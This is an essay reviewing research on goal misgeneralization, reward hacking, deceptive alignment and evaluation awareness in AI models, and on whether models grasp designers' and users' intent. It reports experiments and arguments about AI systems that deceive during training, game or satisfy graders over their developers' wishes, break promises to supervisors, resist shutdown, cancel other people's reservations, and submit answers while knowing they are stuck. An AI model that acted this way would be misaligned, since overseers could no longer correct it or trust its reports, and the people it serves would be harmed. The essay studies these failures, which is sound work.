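# Whether "what the designers intend" becomes an easily learned goal for knowledgeable AI models

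## How training can leave a model's goal undecided

Developers of modern AI systems choose a score instead of writing out what a system should do in each situation. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a large mathematical function until its outputs score well on a set of examples. The finished function is called a model. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting over time, the model is usually called an agent, and the score is a reward it earns by taking actions in an environment.

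The intended goal is the behaviour the designers want from the model, including in situations the training examples did not cover. Training checks the model's behaviour only on those examples, so it may instead produce a rival goal, meaning any other goal that would have earned the same or nearly the same reward on them. The designers may not learn which goal they got until circumstances change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) traces public discussion of this problem back to at least 2016 and reports the first experiments to demonstrate it.

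### The coin at the end of the level

The best known of those experiments uses CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and finishes by touching a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. A computer generates new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route, but in every training level the coin was next to the wall at the far right. An agent trying to get the coin would therefore make the same moves and earn the same 10 points as one trying to reach the end of the level.

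Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The trained agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Raw scores make the coin seem more important to the agent than it was, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same test, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, a gap that may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and also made the coin invisible, which barely changed the agent's reward.

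What the agent had learned instead is harder to identify than it seems. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. One training run had produced different stand-ins for the coin in two parts of the same system, which is a reason to use the phrase "the model's goal" with some caution.

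This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues define it as a case where a model trained with correct feedback keeps its capabilities in a new situation, but behaves there in a way that fits an unintended goal. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Their definition does not require the model to contain an explicit goal or to desire anything.

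Another of their cases shows why it matters that a model keeps its capabilities. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe each one. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and scored around zero, an ordinary breakdown that did less harm than following the wrong bot.

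### Correct rewards and faulty ones

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which a system gets a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that human judges were training to grab a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, where it looked like a grasp, and the judges rewarded it. The claw scored well on the reward it received in training, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on its own training reward in the new levels.

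With real products, it can be hard to tell whether training left the goal undecided or the feedback rewarded the wrong behavior. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the people rating its answers had rarely seen such requests, their ratings had not ruled out "give an informative answer" as an alternative to the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

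A model trained with correct feedback on narrow data could still settle on what its designers intend, although the training doesn't single out that goal. Faulty feedback makes this less likely because it rewards the model for departing from the intended goal.

### Why the data cannot settle the matter

Shah and colleagues give a small numerical example. An assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from her past bookings. It scores each flight by adding a weight times the cost, a weight times the number of stops, and a further weight if the flight is at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice dislikes all three, with true weights of −1, −5 and −3. She once took a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a night flight with one stop at 4 and a daytime flight with one stop at 8. Her true weights give these flights −10, −12 and −13, so the one she chose scores highest. The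 weights +1, −5 and +2, which describe somebody who enjoys paying more and flying at night, give scores of 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight scores highest again. The second booking on record also fits both sets of weights. An assistant that learned the wrong set would book Alice the flight she would like least.

The same is true of a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. If two settings of those numbers do equally well on the training data, the data give no reason to prefer either, even if the network would behave very differently elsewhere under each. Which setting training reaches depends on chance, such as the random values it starts from, and on inductive bias, which is whatever makes training more likely to reach one solution than another that fits the data equally well.

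An obvious remedy is to add discriminating examples, which are training cases where the intended goal and a rival goal call for different actions. In CoinRun, small changes to the training levels worked. Langosco and colleagues saw a great improvement once 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and Shah and colleagues found it was enough to vary the coin's position within the last fifth of the level.

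Other tasks need more discriminating cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few may not be enough. If the return from a level runs from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of training levels discriminate between the two goals, an agent that perfectly pursues the rival goal loses reward only in those levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best score. If α is no larger than ε, the agent with the wrong goal falls within that margin, and training may produce it.

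They proved that this can happen and then looked for it in three maze games. In one, a mouse was meant to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Standard training produced mice that went to the corner instead until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests needed about the same share of levels that distinguish the two goals, while 1% was enough in the third game. Training that seeks out the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result needed fewer distinguishing levels. This method still assumes that someone can produce such levels and reward the agent correctly in them.

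That assumption is hard to meet for a system operating in the real world. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alice always met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" would have led to the same bookings throughout training, and few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

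So which goal the model learns must depend partly on inductive bias, which is poorly understood. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour rival goals that are simpler for the network to learn, or that bring reward more often along the way. But it is unclear what makes a goal simpler. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger describes a similar choice for an image classifier and says that it always goes by colour.

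Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found roughly the reverse. They trained 108 agents to seek objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. Shape tended to guide the choice more than colour, with the cross the most salient feature and black the least. Whether colour or shape has more influence evidently depends on the network and the particular objects it is shown.

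Earlier training also affected what the agent valued. When Brown and Young trained an agent on one object and then another, the agent still valued features of the first object somewhat, even where the later training didn't require them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new features. Swapping the order of the two stages could change the result considerably. These experiments used toy mazes, but large AI systems are also trained in stages.

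### What a language model knows beforehand

The CoinRun agent learned from pixels and rewards. It had no concept of money, of collecting things, or of a designer who might have wanted it to do one thing rather than another. It had to build any concept of the coin from visual features, during training that rewarded running to the right just as well as going for the coin.

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using enormous quantities of it. This is called pretraining. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to shape how it behaves, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. According to Brown and Young, the most advanced systems also imitate example answers and practise on problems whose solutions a program can check, and some training stages specifically target the model's values.

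During pretraining, the model learns about the world, and researchers call this knowledge a world model. People wrote most of the text, so the world model includes a great deal about people, their wishes, and what they mean when they ask for something. It also includes knowledge of how AI is trained. Ngo and colleagues asked a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 difficult questions about its own architecture and training, and it got 85% of them right. They expect capable models to know, in particular, which behaviour their supervisors are looking for.

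Fine-tuning might therefore make a concept already in the model serve as its goal, which is usually called pointing at the concept. The CoinRun agent had no such concept to point at, so its training had to build a goal from scratch. In an example from Ngo and colleagues, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it followed them in French as well. This suggests that training may have drawn on a broader concept of following instructions. But language models also misgeneralize. One that Shah and colleagues tested would ask its user "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2.

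### Three ways to track the objective

Suppose that training becomes so varied that only a model that fully understands the training objective can score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three ways a model could then come to behave as the objective demands.

- **Internal alignment.** The objective itself has become the model's goal. The model pursues it directly and does not have to look up what it is.
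- **Corrigible alignment.** The model's picture of the world contains an account of the objective, and the model's goal points to that account. If the account improves, the behaviour improves with it.
- **Deceptive alignment.** The model has such an account too, but its goal is something else. It behaves as the objective demands because that serves its own goal, typically by keeping training from changing it.

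*Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* retells an analogy by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris in which God looks for people who do what God wants. Jesus has the same aims as God. Martin Luther studies the Bible to learn what it requires, then does it. Blaise Pascal obeys because he expects to go to heaven for it.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate Pascal's route with a simple example. A robot will run five times on a grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Only the first two runs are training, and any visit to B during them leads to a correction that makes A the robot's goal from then on. If the robot goes straight to B, it gets there only once, whereas if it goes to A twice and then to B, it gets there three times. The robot has reason to wait only if its goal extends past the next correction, it knows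 that it is being selected and for what, and it expects the threat of correction to end.

A discriminating example such as a moved coin exposes an agent that only runs right, but it would not expose a deceptively aligned agent, which would fetch the moved coin as readily as an honest one. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about an intended and a deceptive version of a future system. Both would behave identically throughout training, so training could produce either.

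The scheme comes from an analysis presented as speculative. It applies to models that search for actions that serve an explicit goal of their own, and CoinRun's agent may well not do this. It also concerns the training objective, which is only the designers' attempt to express what they want, so a model whose goal points at a faulty reward will follow the faults.

A model's goal can point to an account of the objective only if the model already has one. Hubinger and colleagues saw this as an obstacle, because a model that has such an account also meets one of the conditions for deceptive alignment. Pretraining now supplies much of that knowledge before fine-tuning begins, and some therefore hope that "do what the designers intend" will be an easy goal to learn. The question is whether fine-tuning a model that already understands people tends to turn that understanding into its goal, or whether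 it can just as easily settle on a spurious cue (a feature that goes along with the right answer in training but not in general) or some other rival, even though the model knows what its designers meant.

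## The argument that knowledge makes the intended goal easy to learn

Several writers on AI safety have argued that the knowledge a model gains in pretraining makes the intended goal easier to learn. They disagree about how much easier, and they don't all have the same goal in mind, but their arguments share four premises and a conclusion.

1. A model that knows a great deal about people already represents what its designers intend.
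2. Pointing at that concept costs less than building a new stand-in for it, because fewer things inside the model have to change.
3. Training tends to settle on goals that are cheap in this sense and that the model already represents.
4. Training contains enough discriminating examples to penalise a model that follows spurious cues.

So training tends to select the intended goal.

According to this argument, a goal is easier to learn when it uses something the model already computes, because training changes the model in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the score on the current batch of examples. Suppose a scheduling assistant already works out what Alice would like whenever it reads her messages. A small adjustment can make its bookings depend on that result, which improves the score at once. A detector for some new cue would take many steps to build and might not improve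 the score until it was nearly complete.

But a model that has read widely also has concepts of many rivals to the intended goal, such as what a rater will like or what will pass an automatic test. Prior knowledge therefore makes the intended goal easier to learn than cues the model would have to learn from scratch, but not easier than these rivals, unless the intended goal is simpler. Some researchers have tried to settle whether it is by counting the bits needed to specify each goal. If it isn't simpler, which goal the model learns depends on the training examples where the goals call for different behaviour.

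### Wentworth's noisy window

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) asks whether ordinary deep learning might produce an AI with human values without anyone first solving the alignment problem. He puts the chance at about 10%.

Wentworth begins by imagining a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, including the choices that express their values, so information about those values must be somewhere in it. But nobody could easily say where, which means good prediction doesn't guarantee what he calls a simple embedding, a short way of picking that information out.

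Neural networks that learn to predict their data often end up with a single neuron, or a single direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that summarises whatever about a thing matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference at a distance, because noise in between wipes that information out. A network with limited capacity can't pass along every detail, so it does better with summaries. He thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that it includes information about values, much as "tree" includes information about branching patterns. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will have a simple embedding of human values.

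The next step is to train the model on feedback about what people want. Feedback is always an imperfect proxy for what people value, so a model would score best by learning to predict the feedback process itself, mistakes included. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy for the model to learn this. A model that already had a concept of human values could then score well by using it, and training would not push it toward anything else. This requires data that is accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how the developers collected it. He warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions at once.

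If the embedding is simple, he puts the chance that training will use it as hoped at 10 to 20%. Multiplying this by the 70% chance of a simple embedding gives 7 to 14%, or about 10% overall, and he halves that for the long term. He expects most training objectives to match human values so poorly that a little data would expose the gap. Developers would have to try many objectives and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, which would also select systems for looking good.

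His argument shows that the fourth premise needs a condition. Examples that discriminate between the intended goal and a rival help only if the feedback marks the rival as mistaken. In the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, extra discriminating levels helped because the reward was correct in all of them. When human ratings supply the reward, however, a case that separates "what people value" from "what the raters reward" is by definition one where the ratings are wrong and the rival is rewarded, so more data of that sort pulls a model away from the intended goal.

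### Wheaton's order of events

In 2023, David Wheaton reached a far more optimistic conclusion on a narrower question. He estimated a less than 1% chance that deceptive alignment would arise by default in AI powerful enough to transform society. His argument depends on the order in which a model acquires what deception requires: a goal, concern for outcomes beyond the current training episode, an understanding of the training objective, and situational awareness. Situational awareness here means the model knows that it is in training and that its current actions affect how training will change it.

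On his account, the model understands the intended objective before it forms long-term goals. Pretraining text is full of instructions and ethical judgements, so the model learns those concepts early. Pretraining does not reward long-term goals, because it scores each prediction separately and a worse prediction now never earns a better score later. When fine-tuning starts to reward goal-directed behaviour, the model already has the concept of following directions within ethical limits, so it would gain nothing by learning and maintaining a separate proxy for that concept.

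A model might still learn a rival goal before it understands what its trainers want. It has no reason to hide that goal until the goal concerns what happens after the next correction. Before then, examples where the two goals call for different behavior will expose the rival goal, and training can replace it. Wheaton thinks this period would be long, because training changes a model only in ways that help on the current batch, and caring about later batches doesn't help on the current one. The danger comes if the model develops a long-term rival goal before it understands what its trainers want, or at about the same time.

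One objection is that the model's understanding will be imperfect. Wheaton responds by imagining a model whose designers want it to follow directions unless doing so would violate ethical norms. The model misunderstands some of the norms, and its goal is this mistaken version of what the designers want. It can't pretend to share the designers' goal while pursuing its own, because it doesn't represent the two goals as different. When the mistake leads to a bad action in training, the model loses reward, and training improves both its concept of what the designers want and its goal.

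Suppose another model has the same mistaken concept of what its trainers want, but its goal is to make paperclips. Unlike the first model, it represents its goal separately from what its trainers want, and it can do what it thinks they want as a way to make paperclips. Training can therefore keep improving its understanding without changing its goal.

So the model's idea of the objective doesn't have to be accurate, as long as that idea is its goal. This is a good reply to the worry, but it depends on the goal and the idea staying the same. If training ties the goal to an early version of the concept and the model later forms a better one, it again has separate representations of its goal and the objective. In Shlegeris's analogy, Luther's aims improve as he reads on, but someone who memorised a bad translation and stopped reading would keep its errors.

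Wheaton also argues that the discriminating examples must exist. A deceptive model changes its behaviour in training to avoid correction, so its own goal must call for different actions from the intended goal in at least some training cases. Without such cases, some other goal would have to match "follow directions within ethical limits" almost perfectly across a very varied training set, and he finds it hard to imagine one that would.

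At least one candidate is "do whatever earns reward". Wheaton sets aside models that aim directly at reward as a separate danger, which is reasonable in an argument about deception. But this leaves the broader argument incomplete, because a model that pursues reward hasn't adopted the intended goal either.

### Herd's proposal to choose the goal by hand

In *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), Seth Herd also holds that concepts a model has already learned make better goals than goals built up from rewards. He would let a system learn by any method that works, stop it, and then select one of its concepts as the goal, rather than rely on rewards to find the right one.

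He compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. Reinforcement learning is like showing it many examples of people helping each other and nothing else. The alien might learn something subtly different, such as charity with a negative connotation. You would have a better chance if you could read its mind and signal whenever it was thinking about kindness. A shared language would help even more, because you could just use the word.

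Herd prefers existing concepts partly because training on prediction provides more information than training on reward. A system that predicts the next piece of data can compare its whole prediction with what actually came, whereas a reward is a single number. He therefore expects prediction to produce richer concepts, though he says he knows of no rigorous comparison.

He describes three ways of making the selection:

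- In an agent with a critic, the part that estimates future reward, researchers would get the agent to think about the desired concept and then strengthen the connections from that concept to the critic. The idea comes from the researcher Steven Byrnes.
- In a network that contains a search for ways to reach a goal, they would find the search and aim it at a different learned concept. This plan is Wentworth's.
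- In an agent built around a language model, they would state the goal in words.

Each has problems. Researchers might pick out the wrong concept, or one that fits present circumstances but fails in very different ones. The concept's effective meaning can also drift if any part of the network keeps learning.

When a reader objected that reinforcement learning also selects from learned concepts, Herd agreed that training on human feedback probably does. He added that the goals it selects are poorly specified and potentially dangerous, along the lines of "do things people like in these contexts". Because Herd wants an alternative to reinforcement learning, his concession is useful support for the idea that fine-tuning selects existing concepts, but it gives no reason to expect the selected concept to be the intended goal.

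### Human values, instructions and intentions

Wentworth's 70% is for human values. Wheaton has in mind a model that follows directions within ethical limits. Herd favours a third target, which he calls "do what I mean and check", and argues for it in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024).

His model for this is a good employee. If told to increase sales of one product, the employee won't do it by taking customers from another, because the boss may not want that. Even if the employee is certain the boss deep down wants a holiday, they won't clear the next month's calendar without asking. An assistant whose goal was the boss's values might clear it if it judged the boss would be better off. An assistant that took instructions literally might take customers from the other product, since nobody had ruled it out.

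"What the designers intend" differs from all of these because the designers usually aren't the people giving the instructions. Someone who asks for advice on shoplifting means exactly what they say, but the designers may still want the model to refuse. The designers may intend the model to follow instructions in most cases and use ethical judgement in others.

This makes the first premise harder to satisfy. Almost everything people have written contains evidence about human values, but only a few documents describe what one company wants from one model. A concept of human values would still be useful, and Wentworth expects a model trained for some other task to use it to fill in what the task leaves unsaid. But an estimate for human values can't be applied unchanged to designers' intentions.

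Developers also train for several things at once. Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) lists roughly four: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. By then he had become more confident that developers would aim for instruction-following but less confident that it would be easy to achieve, partly because a small error in the concept can matter a great deal. A model whose goal is to carry out the last instruction it received has a reason to resist the next one, including an instruction to shut down, because obeying it would leave the job unfinished. The designers would want a model that stays open to new instructions, but the two models would rarely behave differently on ordinary tasks that run to completion.

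### What models know about their own situation

Wheaton's order of events requires models to develop situational awareness late. He thought pretraining would teach little of it, because most web text contains no information about the model being trained on it, and awareness of being in training wouldn't help a model predict the next word. Researchers have since studied a related ability, whether models can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

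Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for that distinction inside six models with public weights. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, each pair differing only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator, and averaged the differences in each model's internal activity to get a direction. They then tested how well this direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer.

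For one family, Olmo 3, they could also compare snapshots from each stage of training. The distinction was already present at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning on example answers sharpened it, and later stages changed it little. Pushing the model's activity towards the "test" side made it write more about being tested, to some degree even in the pretrained snapshots.

So a pretrained model picks up something that Wheaton expected it to lack, though how much is uncertain. The model may instead be detecting that benchmark questions differ from ordinary messages in topic, style and length, although the matched pairs make that less likely. Being able to tell a test from a chat is also much less than knowing that training is about to change one's goals.

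Pretrained models also seldom put the distinction into words. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave snapshots of the same family 444 harmful or adversarial requests, eight times each, and had another model check the written reasoning for remarks that this might be a test. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the reasoning contained such a remark. The rate rose when developers fine-tuned the model on example answers, probably because some of the examples contained such remarks, including 21% of those for a large set of safety prompts. Training on preferred answers then lowered the rate sharply. Reinforcement learning raised it again, by about half on average over that stage.

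This fits Wheaton's picture of pretraining fairly well, but it also means that later training can add situational awareness quickly. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability increases with model size.

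A model's unprompted writing can be a poor guide to what it recognises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, while its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted less often, at a rate of 2.3% compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

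### Whether later training can change the goal

Suppose Wheaton is right that, at the start of fine-tuning, a model understands its designers before it has any significant goals. Developers then train it with a lot of reinforcement learning, much of it on problems that a program can grade. If understanding the designers first protects the intended goal, the model should keep that goal through this later training.

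In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 through part of this training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that it might be facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment tests. It also reasoned more about grading and oversight in general, even on a task where its reasoning did not get longer. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic, which reported that Opus 4.5 more often mentioned being tested as training went on, as Marius Hobbhahn notes in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

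Safety training did not reduce this reasoning consistently. Between the late o3 snapshot and the released model, the share of responses that contained it fell from 54.9% to 2.7% on one test and from 62.1% to 58.3% on another, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% on a third. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the large fall happened because the model's motives improved or because it stopped writing such thoughts down.

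A model can think about its grader without making the grader's approval its goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for that goal more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of the same o3 snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

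A snapshot from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A model that put its developers first would have shown the opposite pattern. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers ran the same comparison on 14 coding tests, using harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence tended to grow during training on these tests too, while preferences among the other authorities changed little.

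As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority, and the method correctly identified that authority on a set of short Python tasks. But the o3 snapshots had received no safety training, and the tests were mostly about coding. The measure also can't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, or how far ahead its goals extend, so Wheaton's estimate for deceptive alignment remains untested. The results are harder to reconcile with the broader argument, because o3 had already been pretrained when this reinforcement learning began, yet it increasingly favored the grader's preferences over its developers' as training continued.

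Højmark and colleagues also explain why more varied training may not help. Like a deceptively aligned model, a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants and does it will still fetch the coin when it is moved. It earns as much reward as a model with the intended goal when the grader is right, and more when the grader is wrong. The fourth premise may well hold for cues like the position of a coin, but it fails for the goal of satisfying the grader.

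The other premises may even help explain the result. A model that knows how AI companies work probably has a concept of what its grader rewards before reinforcement learning starts. As the argument predicts, the model may have adopted a goal that was easy to learn because it already had the concept, but adopted what the grader rewards rather than what the designers intend.

A model that has settled on the intended goal may not keep it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* found that a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training went on. Reasoning about the reward process also increased again after safety-trained models received further capabilities training. The paper does not study this second effect in depth. If the effect holds up, understanding the designers before acquiring goals would not keep the intended goal in place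 through further training.

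## Whether language models know what is intended: inferring intent and asking clarifying questions

The hopeful argument assumes that a model with enough knowledge of people already represents what its designers intend. Most of the relevant experiments test whether a model can tell what a user wants from an incomplete request, which is slightly different. The designers of an assistant usually want it to do what the user meant, so a model that misreads the user will often misread the designers too. Success at reading users is weaker evidence than failure, because designers also want things, such as refusals, that no user asks for.

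Inferring what a user wants, noticing ambiguity and asking a useful clarifying question are separate abilities. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to book dinner with Bob on Friday. The assistant might infer from her past messages that she wants somewhere quiet, notice that she could mean this Friday or the next, and ask which she means. Asking whether Bob likes wine wouldn't resolve that ambiguity. An assistant that doesn't ask may still have noticed the ambiguity and guessed.

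### Working out what a request leaves out

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The model started with an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by another model that had the full requirements. The researchers then continued the same conversation in two separate runs, one where the model built the software and one where it answered about five questions on what the client wanted.

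OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, but its software passed all the tests in only 67% of the projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 84% and 63%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a partly correct answer earned half marks, while a single failed test meant the whole project failed. Still, once the best models had talked to the client, they could explain most of what the client wanted. The models were instructed to ask about missing details, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed the gaps unprompted.

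Models do much worse when they have to find the missing requirements in evidence that nobody points out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) presents 64 software and research tasks in which even the user doesn't know all the requirements, but the project's files and behaviour reveal the rest. In one example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a feature that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

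When the instructions listed every requirement, the eight leading models in the study completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks. With partial instructions, their success rates on the first attempt fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64% to 11%.

That drop exaggerates how little the models understood. An attempt succeeded only if it met all five of a task's requirements. The share of requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol met fell from 89% to 49%. The tasks also require investigation, not just an understanding of people. A leading model could probably have said that the shop owner doesn't want to charge anyone twice, but the hard part was discovering that a retry would cause a double charge.

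The agent often had the evidence but didn't use it. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, including some by weaker models, and attributed 72 of them to mishandled evidence. In 21, the agent's own test run showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. Leading models also met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first attempt when the prompt told them to treat the request as evidence of what the project needed, rather than to follow it literally.

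A model can learn what a user wants and still fail to deliver it. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user revealed the requirements of a coding task gradually, which roughly halved the success rate of the strongest models. Missing information was rarely the only reason they failed. They also forgot requirements and introduced bugs as the feedback accumulated.

I would not read these failures as showing that models lack a concept of what the user wants.

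They show that a model can have the concept of what is intended and still misinterpret a particular request. Wheaton's argument already allows for such mistakes. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the premise, that the model has the concept but can misjudge what a given person wants.

Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, are more pessimistic. They write of AI that grasping the unstated context behind a request "is not yet among its skills". One of their examples is an agent that got somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The results from Upwork projects suggest this is too sweeping, at least when a model can ask questions.

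As a remedy, *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* proposes a measurement named after the spirits that grant wishes exactly as worded. The genie coefficient would measure the distance between what an agent did and what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. It would cover both misreading a request, such as by buying a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee, and doing the right thing destructively, such as by hacking an airline to book a flight.

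One proposal for measuring this, which has no results yet, is to put agents in isolated copies of real systems, with real tools and tempting shortcuts. Testers would make the same request in contexts that call for different actions, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also vary the software around the model, since it determines how much the agent can do without checking with the user.

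A genie coefficient would help people decide whether to trust an agent, but it couldn't show on its own whether the agent knew what its user intended. The gym agent may not have realised that its user would object to throwing other people out of the class, or it may have realised this and done it anyway. To find out, testers would have to ask the model separately what the user wanted, as Li and colleagues did.

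### Noticing a gap and asking about it

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 reports of software problems that had been shortened so that important details were missing. The models could question a simulated user who had the full versions, but they rarely did so unless the prompt explicitly told them to. Even with encouragement, only Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) could reliably distinguish the shortened reports from the full ones. Yet when the researchers required the models to ask questions, all six solved significantly more of the problems.

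In a harder test, the gaps become apparent only once work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five gaps. These gaps are missing information, ambiguous requests or contradictory requirements. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if a question addressed one of the gaps.

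When given all the information they needed, each of the four models passed at least 86% of the database tasks within three tries. When they had to ask for missing information, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed fewer than 40%. No model passed much more than 10% of the software tasks. The models date from early 2026, and later ones may ask more readily.

The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks and mostly continued with wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61%, but it often noticed a problem without acting on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

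A model sometimes has to investigate before it can notice a gap. The share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved fell from 61% to 11% when it could read the request but not explore the database. For example, a request for "overcrowded" schools looks normal until the model finds that the database has no such category.

Choosing the right question also takes reasoning. *QuestBench* (2025) gives models problems that they could solve if they asked for the right missing fact. OpenAI's o1-preview picked the right question in over 90% of grade-school maths problems, but only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. None of the problems involve human wishes, so a badly chosen question may reflect weak reasoning rather than a poor understanding of people.

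Clarifying behaviour "remains scarce in practice", according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026). One likely reason is that common benchmarks give full instructions and score only the finished work, so a model that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks. Training on human preferences could also discourage questions if raters tend to choose a complete answer over a clarifying question.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make models better at clarifying what a user means. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave models ambiguous questions and varied how much the models reasoned before responding. GPT-5.4 mini asked for very few clarifications at any reasoning setting above low. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to one interpretation of the question rather than to check whether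 that interpretation was right.

### When asking becomes the habit

A model can also ask too many questions. Shah and colleagues showed this with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Without training it further, they gave it a prompt containing ten example conversations. In each, a user asked a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as q + f, and the computer asked for their values one at a time before giving the answer.

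The prompt also described the intended behaviour in words. It introduced a computer that can evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for the value of any unknown, and gives the result when it has all the values.

The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. Gopher handled one unknown and three unknowns, although the examples had shown neither. With no unknowns, it tended to ask a question anyway. For 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it gave the correct answer, 8.

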